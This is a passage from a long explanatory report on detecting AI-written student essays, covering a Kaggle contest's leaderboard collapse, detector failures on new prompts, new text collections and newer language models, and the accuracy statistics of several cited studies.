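| Public recipe, with or without spelling correction | 0.972 to 0.977 | 0.894 to 0.905 |
| After repeated pseudo-labelling | 0.983 | 0.922 |
| After rescoring the 50 middle essays | 0.984 | 0.929 |
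| Version entered | 0.986 | 0.932 |
| Version not entered, with a retrained neural network | 0.982 | 0.957 |

Pseudo-labelling raised both scores. That makes sense, since the batch the program learned from included the private essays as well as the public ones.

The fifth-place team tried a similar method but dropped it because the score changed a good deal depending on how the program happened to shuffle the essays. Their own way of learning from the test set gave steadier scores.

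### How far the scores fell

The table gives a sample of the final ranking, with the change from each entrant's public score where it is known.

| Final place | Private AUC | Change from public AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | 0.97 | not listed |
| 8th | 0.96 | −0.006 |
| 130th | 0.91 | −0.059 |
| 365th | 0.90 | −0.062 |
| 1,620th | 0.89 | −0.073 |
| 2,568th | 0.80 | not listed |
| 3,049th | 0.71 | −0.084 |
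| 3,719th | 0.62 | −0.174 |
| 4,196th | 0.50 | not listed |

Most of these figures come from CLIST's *Standings LLM* and a second extract of the same ranking. The scores for fourth place (0.97), 2,568th place (0.80) and 4,196th place (0.50, no better than guessing) come from entrants' pages on CLIST.

The scores drop quickly at the top and then level off, with only about 0.01 separating 365th place from 1,620th. This is what one would expect if many teams were running variations on the same few notebooks. The eighth-place entrant's score barely fell on the hidden essays, which was enough to move the entry up more than a thousand places.

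AUC is the share of pairs, each with one AI essay and one human essay, in which a program rates the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written. These programs ordered nearly all the public pairs correctly, so a fall of 0.05 or 0.06 meant a large increase in errors. The 21st-place program's share of wrongly ordered pairs rose nearly fivefold, from 1.4% on the public essays to 6.8% on the private ones. The program in 121st place, which Lizhecheng02 (2024) describes in *Kaggle-LLM-Detect_AI_Generated_Text*, fell from 0.970 to 0.907, so its share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 3% to 9.3%.

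### Tuning to the public leaderboard

Scores fell partly because contestants kept whatever raised their public score. Each team had to nominate a few versions of its program for the final ranking without knowing their private scores, and the public score was a poor guide. Lizhecheng02 describes two versions that both got 0.970 on the public leaderboard but 0.907 and 0.928 on the private one. The first, which finished 121st, combined naive Bayes, a linear classifier and two methods based on decision trees, LightGBM and random forest. The second, scored after the deadline, replaced LightGBM with CatBoost, a similar method, and added a small neural network.

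The 21st-place entrant had a version that scored 0.957 on the private leaderboard, close to eighth place, but did not select it because its public score was 0.004 lower. A silver-medal team also did not select a version that scored about 0.92.

Some entrants also chose their training data to raise the public score. The winner of the fifth efficiency prize tested the sources within DAIGT v2 and kept the ten that raised the score, using three of them only for certain essay prompts. That program finished 327th on the private leaderboard. The entrant who finished 98th had been 15th on the public leaderboard in early January. This entrant removed texts by Mistral and Llama 2 because they lowered the public score, which may have left the detector less prepared for essays unlike those used for the public score.

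A group from a student machine-learning club at Berkeley started from a public notebook that scored 0.963 on the public leaderboard and 0.895 on the private one. They added another classifier and a collection of real and AI-generated scientific abstracts, which have little in common with school essays. Their public score dropped to 0.954, but their private score rose to 0.920 and they came 34th.

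### Guessing the questions

Some entrants guessed the hidden essay prompts, which made their programs even more specialised. The entrant in 113th place trained a separate classifier for each prompt, but this improved the private score only from 0.907 to 0.909. When a program counts four million phrases in perhaps 45,000 essays, many phrases will seem to indicate AI by chance or because of the topic. The silver-medal team tested for this by training without the essays on "Exploring Venus" and "The Face on Mars" and then scoring those essays. Naive Bayes and the linear classifier had overfitted badly, meaning that they had learned details of the training essays that did not help with the new topics, while CatBoost had overfitted least. Lizhecheng02 also found that giving CatBoost more weight improved private scores.

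Chamezopoulos and colleagues criticised this kind of work. Their criticism applies well to the public recipe and the entries derived from it, but much less to the fifth-place DeBERTa models, because nearly all of those models' training data was unrelated to the contest's questions.

Chamezopoulos and colleagues had seen something similar in their own contests on scientific papers. In 2022 the best entries reached F1 scores above 99%, and the organisers suspected that their generated texts were too easy to spot, with stock openings such as "This paper is focused on". They changed the methods for the 2024 contest, but the top four teams again scored above 99%. They still consider the detection of machine-written science an unsolved problem, and think the scores show how hard it is to build a realistic test.

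### Spelling errors in the test essays

The fifth-place team called the test essays "a bit corrupted", and the 21st-place entrant thought they had been manipulated. The essays apparently contained odd spelling, including the AI-written ones. Chatbots rarely misspell words, so a detector trained on ordinary AI essays may learn to associate spelling mistakes with students. It would then mistake AI essays with errors for human work.

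It isn't clear whether the hosts added the errors deliberately. The language models could have produced them, because the hosts gave the models student essays to imitate and ran the models at high temperatures. The fifth-place team thought a faulty spell-checker imitated the errors well enough to use in training. They ran one over about 70% of their PERSUADE texts and 20% of the others, then added typing errors to some of them.

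Most contestants who worked on the problem tried to correct the errors instead. Correcting them raised the 21st-place program's public score by about 0.004 and the 98th-place program's by about 0.001. The 12th-place entrant tried several correction methods, and none helped. Spelling errors therefore explain part of the gap between a contestant's own tests and the leaderboard, but probably only a small part of the later fall in scores.

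### The private essays were probably different

Tuning can't explain the whole fall either. According to CLIST, the entrant in 3,719th place last submitted a program on 1 November 2023, the day after the contest opened. That left hardly any time for tuning, yet the entrant's score fell by 0.174, far more than most.

The fifth-place team found that most of their DeBERTa models scored about 0.01 higher on the private leaderboard than on the public one, while programs that counted phrases fell by 0.06 or more, so the drop wasn't simply due to harder essays. When the team combined DeBERTa with TF-IDF, the combination scored well on the public leaderboard but fell sharply on the private one.

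Scores most likely fell because the public and private parts of the test set held different mixtures of essays, perhaps with different prompts or from different language models. Phrase counts that worked on the public mixture failed on the private one. DeBERTa models trained on a wide range of writing depended less on particular phrases. Training on the whole test set helped phrase-counting programs reach misleadingly high public scores, but it did not cause the gap, since it gave programs access to both parts.

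Large neural networks did not always score well. The 12th-place entrant fine-tuned Mistral 7B as a classifier on 82,000 texts, but scored only 0.642 with it and lacked the computing power to continue. The silver-medal team also failed with Mistral, and their best neural network, a much smaller one, scored 0.887 on the private leaderboard. The breadth and quality of the training texts seem to have mattered more than model size.

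### Did the best models reach 99% accuracy?

The Learning Agency, reporting on the contest for its sister organisation, wrote that the contest had produced strong models with an accuracy of around 99%, though none was completely reliable. Readers cannot check that figure against the leaderboard, which shows AUC. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy depends on how many essays fall on the right side of a threshold.

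On a test with equal numbers of AI and human essays, a program that is 99% accurate must have an AUC of at least 0.98. With 1,000 of each, 99% accuracy allows 20 mistakes. The AUC is lowest, at 0.98, if all 20 are AI essays that scored below every human essay and the other 980 AI essays scored above every human one. The programs in fourth to eighth place had AUCs of about 0.96 to 0.97, so they could not have been 99% accurate on such a test.

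The test could have contained few AI essays. With 100 AI essays and 1,900 human ones, 20 mistakes are again 1% of the total. If all 20 are AI essays labelled as human, the detector has missed a fifth of the AI essays, and its AUC could be as low as 0.80. The 99% figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of essays and the threshold. It may also refer only to the top one or two entries.

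A high AUC doesn't guarantee high accuracy. If a detector gives every AI essay a score of 0.9 and every human essay 0.8, its AUC is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags every human essay as AI-written.

### What a teacher with one essay could use

A contest program received about 9,000 essays at once, but a teacher checking a suspicious essay has only that essay, or perhaps a class set of 30. The public recipe can't build a useful vocabulary from so little text. Some versions kept only phrases that occurred in at least two essays, so a single essay would leave them with no phrases. Pseudo-labelling needs many essays at both ends of the ranking. The 113th-place program used each essay's rank among the others on its prompt, which provides no information when there is only one essay.

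This undermines the purpose of the efficiency prizes, which were meant to encourage programs that schools could afford. The third- and fifth-prize entries in that category were fast enough to run on an ordinary computer, but both used the method that needs a large batch of test essays.

An exam board with thousands of answers to the same few questions could use these methods in principle. Pseudo-labelling would still be risky, because the 21st-place program labelled its top 1,000 essays "AI" whatever their scores. If only 300 candidates had cheated, the program would train on at least 700 honest essays labelled "AI" and learn to flag more like them.

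Several of the best detectors could score an essay without using the other test essays. The sixth-place program compares each essay with a boundary it has already learned. The fifth-place team's DeBERTa model also judged each essay separately, and its score of 0.976 was close to the top of the contest. The first-place team's language-model classifiers and DeBERTa ranker can also score a single essay, and so can its neighbour search if the neighbours come from a stored collection of labelled essays.

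## Do detectors still work on new prompts and new collections of essays?

A detector can do very well on essays like those it was trained on and much worse on essays that answer other prompts or come from another source. Published accuracy figures often don't show this difference, because researchers commonly train and test a detector on the same collection.

Aityan, Claster and colleagues (2025) report a typical score in *A Lightweight Approach to Detection of AI-Generated Texts Using Stylometric Features*. They took 20,000 texts at random from Kaggle's "AI Vs Human Text" collection, half by people and half by AI, and measured 68 features of each, including sentence length, readability and variety of vocabulary. They trained their detector, NEULIF, on about 16,000 of these texts. Its neural network then classified 1,932 of 1,997 test texts correctly, an accuracy of 97%, with an AUC of 0.995.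 It wrongly flagged 28 of the 997 human texts as AI, a false positive rate of 2.8%. Aityan and colleagues report 1.4% because they divided the 28 errors by all 1,997 test texts.

NEULIF's test texts were chosen at random, so the same essay prompts almost certainly appear in the training and test sets. Suppose that language models writing about exploring Venus nearly always mention sulfuric acid and students seldom do. A detector that counts words will learn to treat "sulfuric" as a sign of machine writing, and it will score well on a randomly chosen test set because that set also contains essays about Venus. The word won't help it classify an essay on school uniforms. NEULIF is less exposed to this problem because it measures style instead of counting particular words. Even so, its test texts came from the same sources as its training texts, so the 97% applies only to essays from those sources.

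### Holding back whole essay prompts

A stricter test is to train detectors on essays from some prompts and test them on essays from others. Amangeldi and colleagues did this with DAIGT v2 and HC3 (a collection of questions answered by people and by ChatGPT), training on five topics and testing on seven others. They compared logistic regression on word counts, a recurrent neural network (which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary) and DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that they fine-tuned.

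| Detector | Accuracy | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 1,638 of 9,717 (17%) | 642 of 3,594 (18%) |
| Recurrent network | 88.9% | 839 of 9,717 (9%) | 644 of 3,594 (18%) |
| DistilBERT | 88.1% | 1,311 of 9,717 (13%) | 272 of 3,594 (8%) |

People wrote 73% of the test texts, so a program that never flags anything would be 73% accurate. More than a third of the texts that logistic regression flagged were written by people. Logistic regression had classified 99.2% of its training texts correctly, but any detector does better on the texts it was trained on. Amangeldi and colleagues give no accuracy figure for their earlier random split, so it isn't possible to say by how many points the new topics lowered accuracy.

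The choice of topics also matters. DistilBERT was about 95% accurate on eight other topics, also absent from its training data, that the researchers used to adjust its settings. The training set was also an odd choice for judging essays, because only two of its five topics were essay prompts and the rest were web questions.

Nechita and Raschip (2025), in *A Comparative Study of ML Approaches for Detecting AI-Generated Essays*, ran a cleaner comparison of detectors on familiar and new prompts. Their collection has about 167,000 texts, most of them student essays from PERSUADE and AI essays on the same 15 prompts. They held out all the texts on "Car-free cities", trained on 90% of the rest, and used the other 10% to set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of human texts. They then used the same threshold on the car-free essays, as a school would have to do with a new assignment.

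| Detector | AUC, familiar prompts | AUC, new prompt | AI essays caught, familiar → new | Students wrongly flagged, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.958 | 0.895 | 63% → 50% | 0.8% |
| Recurrent network | 0.971 | 0.872 | 69% → 69% | 12.0% |
| DeBERTa | 0.996 | 0.995 | 92% → 84% | 0.03% |
| Binoculars | 0.675 | 0.772 | 35% → 40% | 0.1% |

The new prompt had 3,349 student essays. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the recurrent network should have flagged about 17 of them, but it flagged about 400. Logistic regression flagged 26 and DeBERTa flagged one. The AUCs of logistic regression and the recurrent network are too close to show that the recurrent network would wrongly flag about fifteen times as many students.

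DeBERTa's result is the best evidence that a detector can cope with a new essay prompt. The researchers had first trained it on about a million general texts from the Kaggle contest's second-place winner, half of them written by humans and half continued by language models. These texts drew on datasets shared by contestants, so they may have included some car-free essays. But a version of DeBERTa without this training also kept its AUC, at 0.99, and flagged only two students. However, the test changed only the prompt. The student essays still came from PERSUADE, and the AI essays still came from the same mixture of language models.

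Binoculars compares two language models' predictions and needs no training essays, so every prompt is equally new to it. Its performance still varied between collections, with an AUC of 0.998 on a set of essays its makers had used in their own tests but only 0.53 to 0.77 on the PERSUADE prompts. Nechita and Raschip found that Binoculars often missed AI texts generated with settings that make unlikely words more common.

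### The Academic Essay Authenticity Challenge

*GenAI Content Detection Task 2* (Chowdhury, Almerekhi and colleagues, 2024) describes the Academic Essay Authenticity Challenge, a contest at the computational linguistics conference COLING 2025. Entrants had to separate human from AI essays in English and Arabic, and the organisers commissioned a new test set.

For training, the organisers chose human essays that students had written by hand or in a supervised classroom, so that no chatbot could have helped with them. The English essays came from two language exams, TOEFL and IELTS, and the Arabic ones from three collections by native speakers and learners. Seven language models wrote the AI essays: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Phi-3.5. For the English essays, each model was instructed to play an exam candidate with a given nationality and level of English,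 and to keep within a word limit. The training sets were small, with 2,070 English and 2,096 Arabic essays.

The final test set, GRACE ("Generated and Real Academic Corpus for Evaluation"), had new human writers. University students had 30 minutes to write 350 to 500 words on a set question, and the organisers added some English coursework. The AI essays came from two new kinds of instruction:

- GPT-4o had to choose a topic, invent ten related ones and pick one of those. It then picked an unrelated profession and a writing style, and wrote a "creative and rigorous" essay from that point of view without mentioning the profession.
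- Claude 3.5 had to rewrite a student's essay with a richer vocabulary and more varied sentences, and expand it greatly. The organisers counted the results as AI essays, although the ideas were partly the student's.

| GRACE | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Human essays | 365 | 95 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 400 | 100 |
| Rewritten by Claude 3.5 | 365 | 98 |

Twenty-five teams entered for English and 21 for Arabic. The organisers ranked them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding AI essays and for finding human essays. Nine English teams scored 0.98 or more. The English winner scored 0.999, with one mistake in 1,130 essays, and the Arabic winner scored 0.984.

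The organisers' baseline, a classifier that counted single words, scored 0.478 in English. It got 49.5% of the essays right, while a program that flagged every essay would have got 68%. This may be partly because the organisers had the language models write on different topics from the students in the training data. A word counter could have learned those topics instead of anything about authorship, which would be little help on the new questions in GRACE.

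### What separated the strong entries from the weak ones

The winning team (Jiao, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *CMI-AIGCX at GenAI Detection Task 2*) ran each essay through Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion weights, without changing those weights. The model represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers. The team averaged these lists over the essay and trained a small neural network to classify the essay from the average.

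They then changed parts of the system to see which mattered. The English score fell only to 0.982 with a simpler final classifier, but to 0.673 without the numbers from Llama. Model size made little difference to Llama 3, which scored 0.992 with eight billion weights and 0.994 with 70 billion. The older Llama 2 scored 0.921 even with 70 billion. Jiao and colleagues attribute this gap to the newer models' training in many languages, which is plausible for Arabic. For English, other improvements between the generations could explain it just as well.

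Using a ready-made language model did not guarantee good results. Lekkala, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *nits_teja_srikar at GenAI Detection Task 2*, fine-tuned DistilBERT and came 20th in English with an accuracy of 77.3%. The official precision and recall figures are only possible if the program caught all 765 AI essays but also flagged 256 of the 365 human ones, or 70%. The entry in 21st place flagged no human essays but missed 546 AI essays. Even the third-placed entry, which scored 0.993, wrongly flagged seven human essays, or about 2%.

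Success in one language didn't guarantee success in the other. The method that won in English came fourth in Arabic, and the Arabic winner came 15th in English with a score of 0.873.

GRACE tests generalisation in some respects, because its writers, questions and AI instructions were all new. The baseline's sharp drop in performance shows that memorised vocabulary was not enough. But both language models that generated GRACE's AI essays had also generated essays for the training set, and the human essays were again mostly short answers to exam-style questions.

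It also kept some easy cues, because an essay a student wrote in half an hour differs in obvious ways from one that Claude has deliberately lengthened and enriched. The sixth-place team scored 0.986 using only measures of style, complexity, bias, subjectivity and emotion, with conventional classifiers such as logistic regression and random forest. Length may have helped less than polish, since the word limits in the training instructions gave detectors less reason to associate long essays with AI. A student who wants to avoid detection would ask for plainer writing than either of GRACE's instructions did, so the winning program's score of 0.999 is weak evidence of how it would do on such an essay.

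### Moving a detector to another collection

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained detectors on one collection of texts and tested them on another. The first collection, from PAN's 2025 contest, held essays, news and fiction. The second, from COLING 2025's contest on general text rather than its essay challenge, included Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts, scientific papers and student essays. The researchers measured 38 linguistic features of each text, kept the 30 most useful for each collection, and trained four conventional classifiers on them. The table gives the F1 scores, with an added row for a program that labels every text AI-generated.

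| Trained on | Classifier | Tested on PAN | Tested on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | Support vector machine | 0.973 | 0.766 |
| PAN | XGBoost | 0.969 | 0.672 |
| PAN | Random forest | 0.958 | 0.749 |
| PAN | Logistic regression | 0.955 | 0.765 |
| COLING | Support vector machine | 0.781 | 0.768 |
| COLING | XGBoost | 0.786 | 0.785 |
| COLING | Random forest | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| COLING | Logistic regression | 0.828 | 0.755 |
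| Nothing | Flag every text | about 0.78 | about 0.77 |

The support vector machine's best score on PAN, 0.9734, would have put it second in that contest. On COLING its score fell by about 0.21, at least partly because its features didn't separate COLING's texts well. Even the same kind of classifier trained on COLING scored only 0.768 there. Results in the other direction are clearer evidence of poor transfer. On PAN, classifiers trained on PAN scored at least 0.955, while those trained on COLING scored 0.78 to 0.83.

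The scores look even worse next to the last row, which shows the F1 from flagging every text as AI. That F1 is respectable because both collections contain more AI texts than human ones. No classifier trained on PAN beat it on COLING. The best classifier trained on COLING wrongly flagged 74% of the human texts in that same collection (2,753 of 3,720) and still had an F1 of about 0.80.

### What the detectors had learned

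What separates human texts from AI ones differs from one collection to the next. PAN's human texts included old novels and work by people who were deliberately disguising their style. The averages that Pudasaini and colleagues publish show how little such differences carry over:

| Average per text | PAN, human | PAN, AI | COLING, human | COLING, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling errors | 14.1 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
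| Paragraphs | 26.4 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Modal verbs ("could", "should") per 1,000 words | 15 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Errors are a strong sign of a human writer in the PAN dataset but a weak one in COLING. Modal verbs suggest a human writer in PAN and a machine in COLING, so a classifier that learned to rely on them in one dataset would misclassify texts in the other. The association between varied vocabulary and human writing also reverses between the two datasets.

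Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a detector's verdict. The most important feature in PAN was the diversity of parts of speech, while the most important in COLING were the number of paragraphs and how far a standard compression program could shrink the text, a rough measure of repetition. They conclude that their detectors had learned to recognise patterns specific to particular collections rather than machine authorship in general.

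One of their measurements weakens that conclusion. They define the diversity of parts of speech as an entropy, and its average is about 2.3 in PAN but 12 in COLING. COLING texts average about 260 words, and the entropy of a text that long can't exceed about 8, even if every word is a different part of speech. The researchers must have calculated the feature differently for the two collections, or misreported it. If they used those values in the transfer tests, some of the failure came from inconsistently measuring the feature that mattered most in PAN.

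The result about paragraph counts is easier to trust. The AI texts that the COLING detector caught had a median of one paragraph, and so did the human texts it wrongly flagged. The human texts it correctly passed had a median of 17. If a student's paragraph breaks disappear when she pastes her essay into a submission form, the essay could look more like AI writing even though its words haven't changed. Short texts were also a problem for the detector. The most common length among the wrongly flagged texts was 34 words.

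Detectors can still fail on new kinds of text after the obvious clues are removed. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) asked language models to match the length of each human text, then removed headings, bullet points, stock openings such as "Certainly!" and other giveaways from the output. They fine-tuned a separate detector for every combination of seven language models, six kinds of instruction and four kinds of text: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. The detectors were nearly perfect on texts like those in their training data, but the accuracy of those trained on abstracts fell as low as 57% on news, where guessing would give 50%.

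Xia and colleagues tested whether any of 80 linguistic features could explain why detectors fail when moved from one kind of text to another. After they corrected for the number of features tested, no single feature explained the failures. Developers are therefore unlikely to fix the problem by removing one misleading cue.

Changing only the instruction reduced accuracy less. Most changes had minor effects, but accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when the language model had been shown three human examples for either the training texts or the test texts, but not both. The Kaggle hosts also showed their models human examples, so a detector trained only on ordinary chatbot essays would have been poorly prepared for the hidden test essays. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) compared two collections of arguments from the Reddit forum Change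 My View, made with differently worded instructions. Again, the wording seemed to matter less than whether the same language models had written the training and test texts.

### Do broader data and plainer features help?

Detector developers could argue that these experiments used narrow training data, and that a detector trained on many kinds of writing would work better on new prompts and essay collections. The Kaggle competition offers some support, since the scores of the fifth-place team's broadly trained DeBERTa models did not drop on the private leaderboard. In Nechita and Raschip's test, the extra stage of training on general text raised the share of AI essays that DeBERTa caught on the new prompt from 74% to 84%, without wrongly flagging more human essays.

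Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, found that training on broad data helped detectors on some new collections but not on others. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MAGE, a collection covering ten kinds of text and 27 language models. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 80% of the AI texts in MAGE and about 90% of those in HC3, which was not in its training data. It caught 53% of AI-written peer reviews and 4% of the AI texts in a collection of academic writing that included student theses. Detectors trained on several collections pooled together also did far worse on new data than on familiar data.

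The most worrying result is how often detectors mistook human writing for machine writing. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested them on the tenth, repeating this so that each kind was left out once. The average AUC was high, at 0.93, but the detectors gave 3,019 of 5,000 human texts (60%) a score of at least 0.95, meaning near-certainty that a machine had written them. A school that used these scores as they stood would have wrongly flagged those texts.

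The case for simpler features depends on which features are used. Word counts reflect an essay's topic as well as its style, and they did badly on GRACE and on Amangeldi and colleagues' new topics. Measures of style did far better on GRACE. In Pudasaini and colleagues' experiment, logistic regression was the weakest of the classifiers trained on COLING when tested on COLING, and the strongest when tested on PAN. These results give some support to Hao's view that counted features hold up better on new essays, but DeBERTa's performance on the car-free essays is a strong counterexample.

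Combining classifiers seems to help more than simplifying them. Pudasaini and colleagues averaged the predictions of their four PAN-trained classifiers and tested this combination on student essays from a third collection. It had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.76 for the support vector machine alone. They had picked the support vector machine because it scored best on PAN, so part of the gain may come from the other three classifiers working better on new texts.

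A detector can also be adjusted to new material with a few examples before it is used. Shen and colleagues briefly adjusted theirs on ten human and ten AI examples of each new kind of text, then combined its scores with those of the original detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, this raised the average share of AI texts caught from 59% to 69%, with improvements on nine of the ten kinds of text. A teacher could generate ten AI answers to an assignment in a few minutes, but the ten human answers would have to come from students known to have written their own, such as a class that answered the same question under supervision.

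## Do detectors still work on essays from newer language models?

A detector learns patterns in the essays it was trained on, so it can fail on essays from a new language model even when the students and the essay prompts stay the same. AI companies release new models several times a year.

Researchers saw signs of this within months of ChatGPT's release. For *ArguGPT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had seven GPT models, from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, write 4,038 argumentative essays, and matched them with 4,115 human essays on the same prompts. The human essays came from Chinese university students, candidates for the TOEFL English exam, and preparation books for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission. A RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on this collection labelled 99% of the test essays correctly, and GPTZero labelled over 90% correctly.

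The next test used 500 essays by models missing from the collection, such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Instant, along with 500 more human essays. GPTZero and another ready-made detector did much worse, and only the fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier still worked consistently.

Teachers also struggled to tell machine-written essays from human ones. When Liu and colleagues tested 43 English instructors in China, they were right 61.6% of the time at first and 67.7% after a little practice, compared with 50% for random guessing. The instructors were best at recognising weak human essays and strong machine ones, so they may have been judging quality as much as authorship.

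### The ETS experiment

Hao, the ETS researcher, tested how well detectors carry over from one OpenAI model to another, using two public essay prompts from the GRE, which ETS runs. One prompt asks whether governments should refuse to fund research with unclear consequences. The other asks whether understanding a society requires studying its major cities.

1. Seven models each wrote 200 essays of about 500 words on each prompt, or 400 per model. Hao added 100 human essays per prompt, 200 in all.
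2. GPT-2, a model from 2019, measured the perplexity of every essay. (Most of the newer models don't give outsiders the probabilities needed for this.) Hao recorded the perplexity of the whole essay and how it varied between sentences, including the mean, median, highest and lowest values.
3. For each model, Hao trained a separate detector on 300 of its essays and 100 human ones. The detectors used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the ones before it.
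4. Hao tested each detector on 100 unused essays from every model, always against the same 100 unused human essays, and calculated the AUC.

Every detector did well on essays from the model it was trained on. Detectors trained on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 or o3-mini also worked on essays from the other four models, with AUCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9, but they did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5. Detectors trained on either of those two models worked fairly well on the other and poorly on the five older models.

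A model's release date alone doesn't explain whether older detectors work on its essays. OpenAI released o3-mini nearly two years after GPT-4, yet detectors for one model worked on the other's essays. The detectors for older models struggled with o4-mini, which came out less than three months after o3-mini. Hao's detectors measured only perplexity, or how predictable a text is to GPT-2, so essays from o4-mini and GPT-5 must differ from the older models' essays on that measure.

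A very different detector, which analyzes how sentences follow one another, also did poorly on text from GPT-5. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) reports that the detector was 89% accurate on text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 92% on text from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, two models it had not been trained on, but only 69% accurate on text from GPT-5.

Hao also trained one detector on essays from all seven models, and it detected each model's essays very well. That is a good reason to train on as many models as possible. It doesn't show that the detector would work on the next model, because its training data already included essays from GPT-5.

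The experiment was small and covered only one company's models, and the same two prompts appeared in both training and testing. With 100 human test essays, one false flag gives a false positive rate of 1%, so the test can't measure the lower rates that schools need. An AUC of 0.8 isn't very good either. It means that, given a human essay and an AI-generated one, the detector rates the human essay as more likely to be AI-generated about one time in five.

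### Eight models from two companies

In the University of Waterloo master's thesis *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, David (2026) tested detectors on text from four OpenAI models and four Anthropic models. The texts were short passages of academic writing, news and fiction, with no student essays. David compared Binoculars, which needs no training examples, with RoBERTa classifiers, one fine-tuned for each model. The table shows the share of AI texts each method caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts.

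| Model | Binoculars, academic | Binoculars, fiction | RoBERTa, academic | RoBERTa, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 62% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0% | 40% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0% | 27% | 100% | 98% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 0% | 30% | 100% | 97% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 49% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 11% | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 5% | 62% | 99% | 97% |
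| Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 6% | 81% | 99% | 95% |

David found that the Binoculars detector caught most of GPT-3.5's academic passages but practically none of those by later OpenAI models. David suggests that the newer models' prose is statistically closer to human writing. Binoculars also relies on two language models from 2023, which may resemble GPT-3.5 more than they resemble the later models.

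The second finding is that trained classifiers work very well on the model they were trained for but may not on others. For OpenAI's models, the shares caught at the same 1% false positive rate were:

| Detector trained on | GPT-3.5 texts | GPT-4o texts | GPT-4.1 texts | o4-mini texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
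| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

A detector trained on GPT-3.5 caught 92% of GPT-4o's texts but only 22% of o4-mini's, while one trained on o4-mini caught 56% of GPT-3.5's. David concludes that detectors trained on newer models work better on older models' texts than the reverse. The Anthropic results don't fully support this, because a detector trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of Claude 4 Sonnet's texts, while one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of Claude 3 Opus's.

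Third, a high AUC can hide these failures, as Hans and colleagues had warned. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.88 on GPT-4o's academic writing but caught none of the texts at a 1% false positive rate. The AUCs of 0.8 and 0.9 in Hao's experiment could hide similar failures. So could those in *Detecting the Machine* (2026), where a RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers had AUCs of 0.976 to 0.993 on answers from five small open models it had not been trained on.

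David fine-tuned DeBERTa detectors on text from several language models at once, then trained them again on the hardest cases, which were the human texts that looked most like AI and the AI texts that looked most human. David says this cut the false positive rate from about 1% to about 0.25% while still catching 90% of AI texts, but the 0.25% figure is for GPT-4o, the most favourable case. For GPT-3.5, the same detector needed a false positive rate of 1.16%, which is no improvement.

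The results also varied widely between training runs. David trained the detector for both companies' models three times, changing only the random choices made during training. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the three versions caught 8%, 16% and 90% of GPT-4o's texts. Retraining on the same data can therefore produce a good detector or a nearly useless one, so developers have to test each version.

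### How recent models' essays differ from students'

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared essays by 14 language models with essays by students. Each model wrote ten essays on each of seven PERSUADE assignments, 980 in all, on subjects such as mobile phones in school, community service and summer projects. Nine of the models were large and recent: four Claude models up to Opus 5.5, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models. The 2,934 student essays had all scored 5 or 6 out of 6.

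All nine large models used more rare word combinations than the students. They also more often described nonhuman things as acting like people. Kimi K2.5, for example, wrote that "the time objection misunderstands how service actually functions".

Clark and colleagues measured predictability by counting how often two- and three-word sequences appear in Wikipedia, which is much cruder than a neural network's perplexity. By this measure, the strong student essays were more predictable than the AI essays, which counts against detectors that treat predictable text as a sign of AI. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers left in the students' misspellings, which would have made the student essays look less predictable.

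The small Llama models and two of the three Olmo models wrote most like the students. The third, Olmo 3 Think, is about the same size but has extra training in reasoning, and it wrote more like the large models. Clark and colleagues suspect that training models to get the right answer in maths and programming, with less reward for being easy to read, makes their prose denser. In a second experiment, they penalised a small model for long sentences, and it began leaving out optional words such as "that", even in some kinds of sentence it had not been trained on.

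This could explain why a model's style sometimes changes sharply from one version to the next, but it doesn't fully explain Hao's results. The older models o1 and o3-mini were also trained to reason, and Hao's detectors grouped them with GPT-4.

A habit that helps identify one model's writing may fade in the next model. Across chat, programming and essays, Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make writing harder to read. A detector that relied on these features would have been worse at recognising text from Opus 5.5.

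Clark and colleagues did not run any detectors on the essays. They also did not ask the models to write like students, so these essays are probably easier to recognise than AI-generated essays that a student has tried to disguise.

### Tests on models released in 2026

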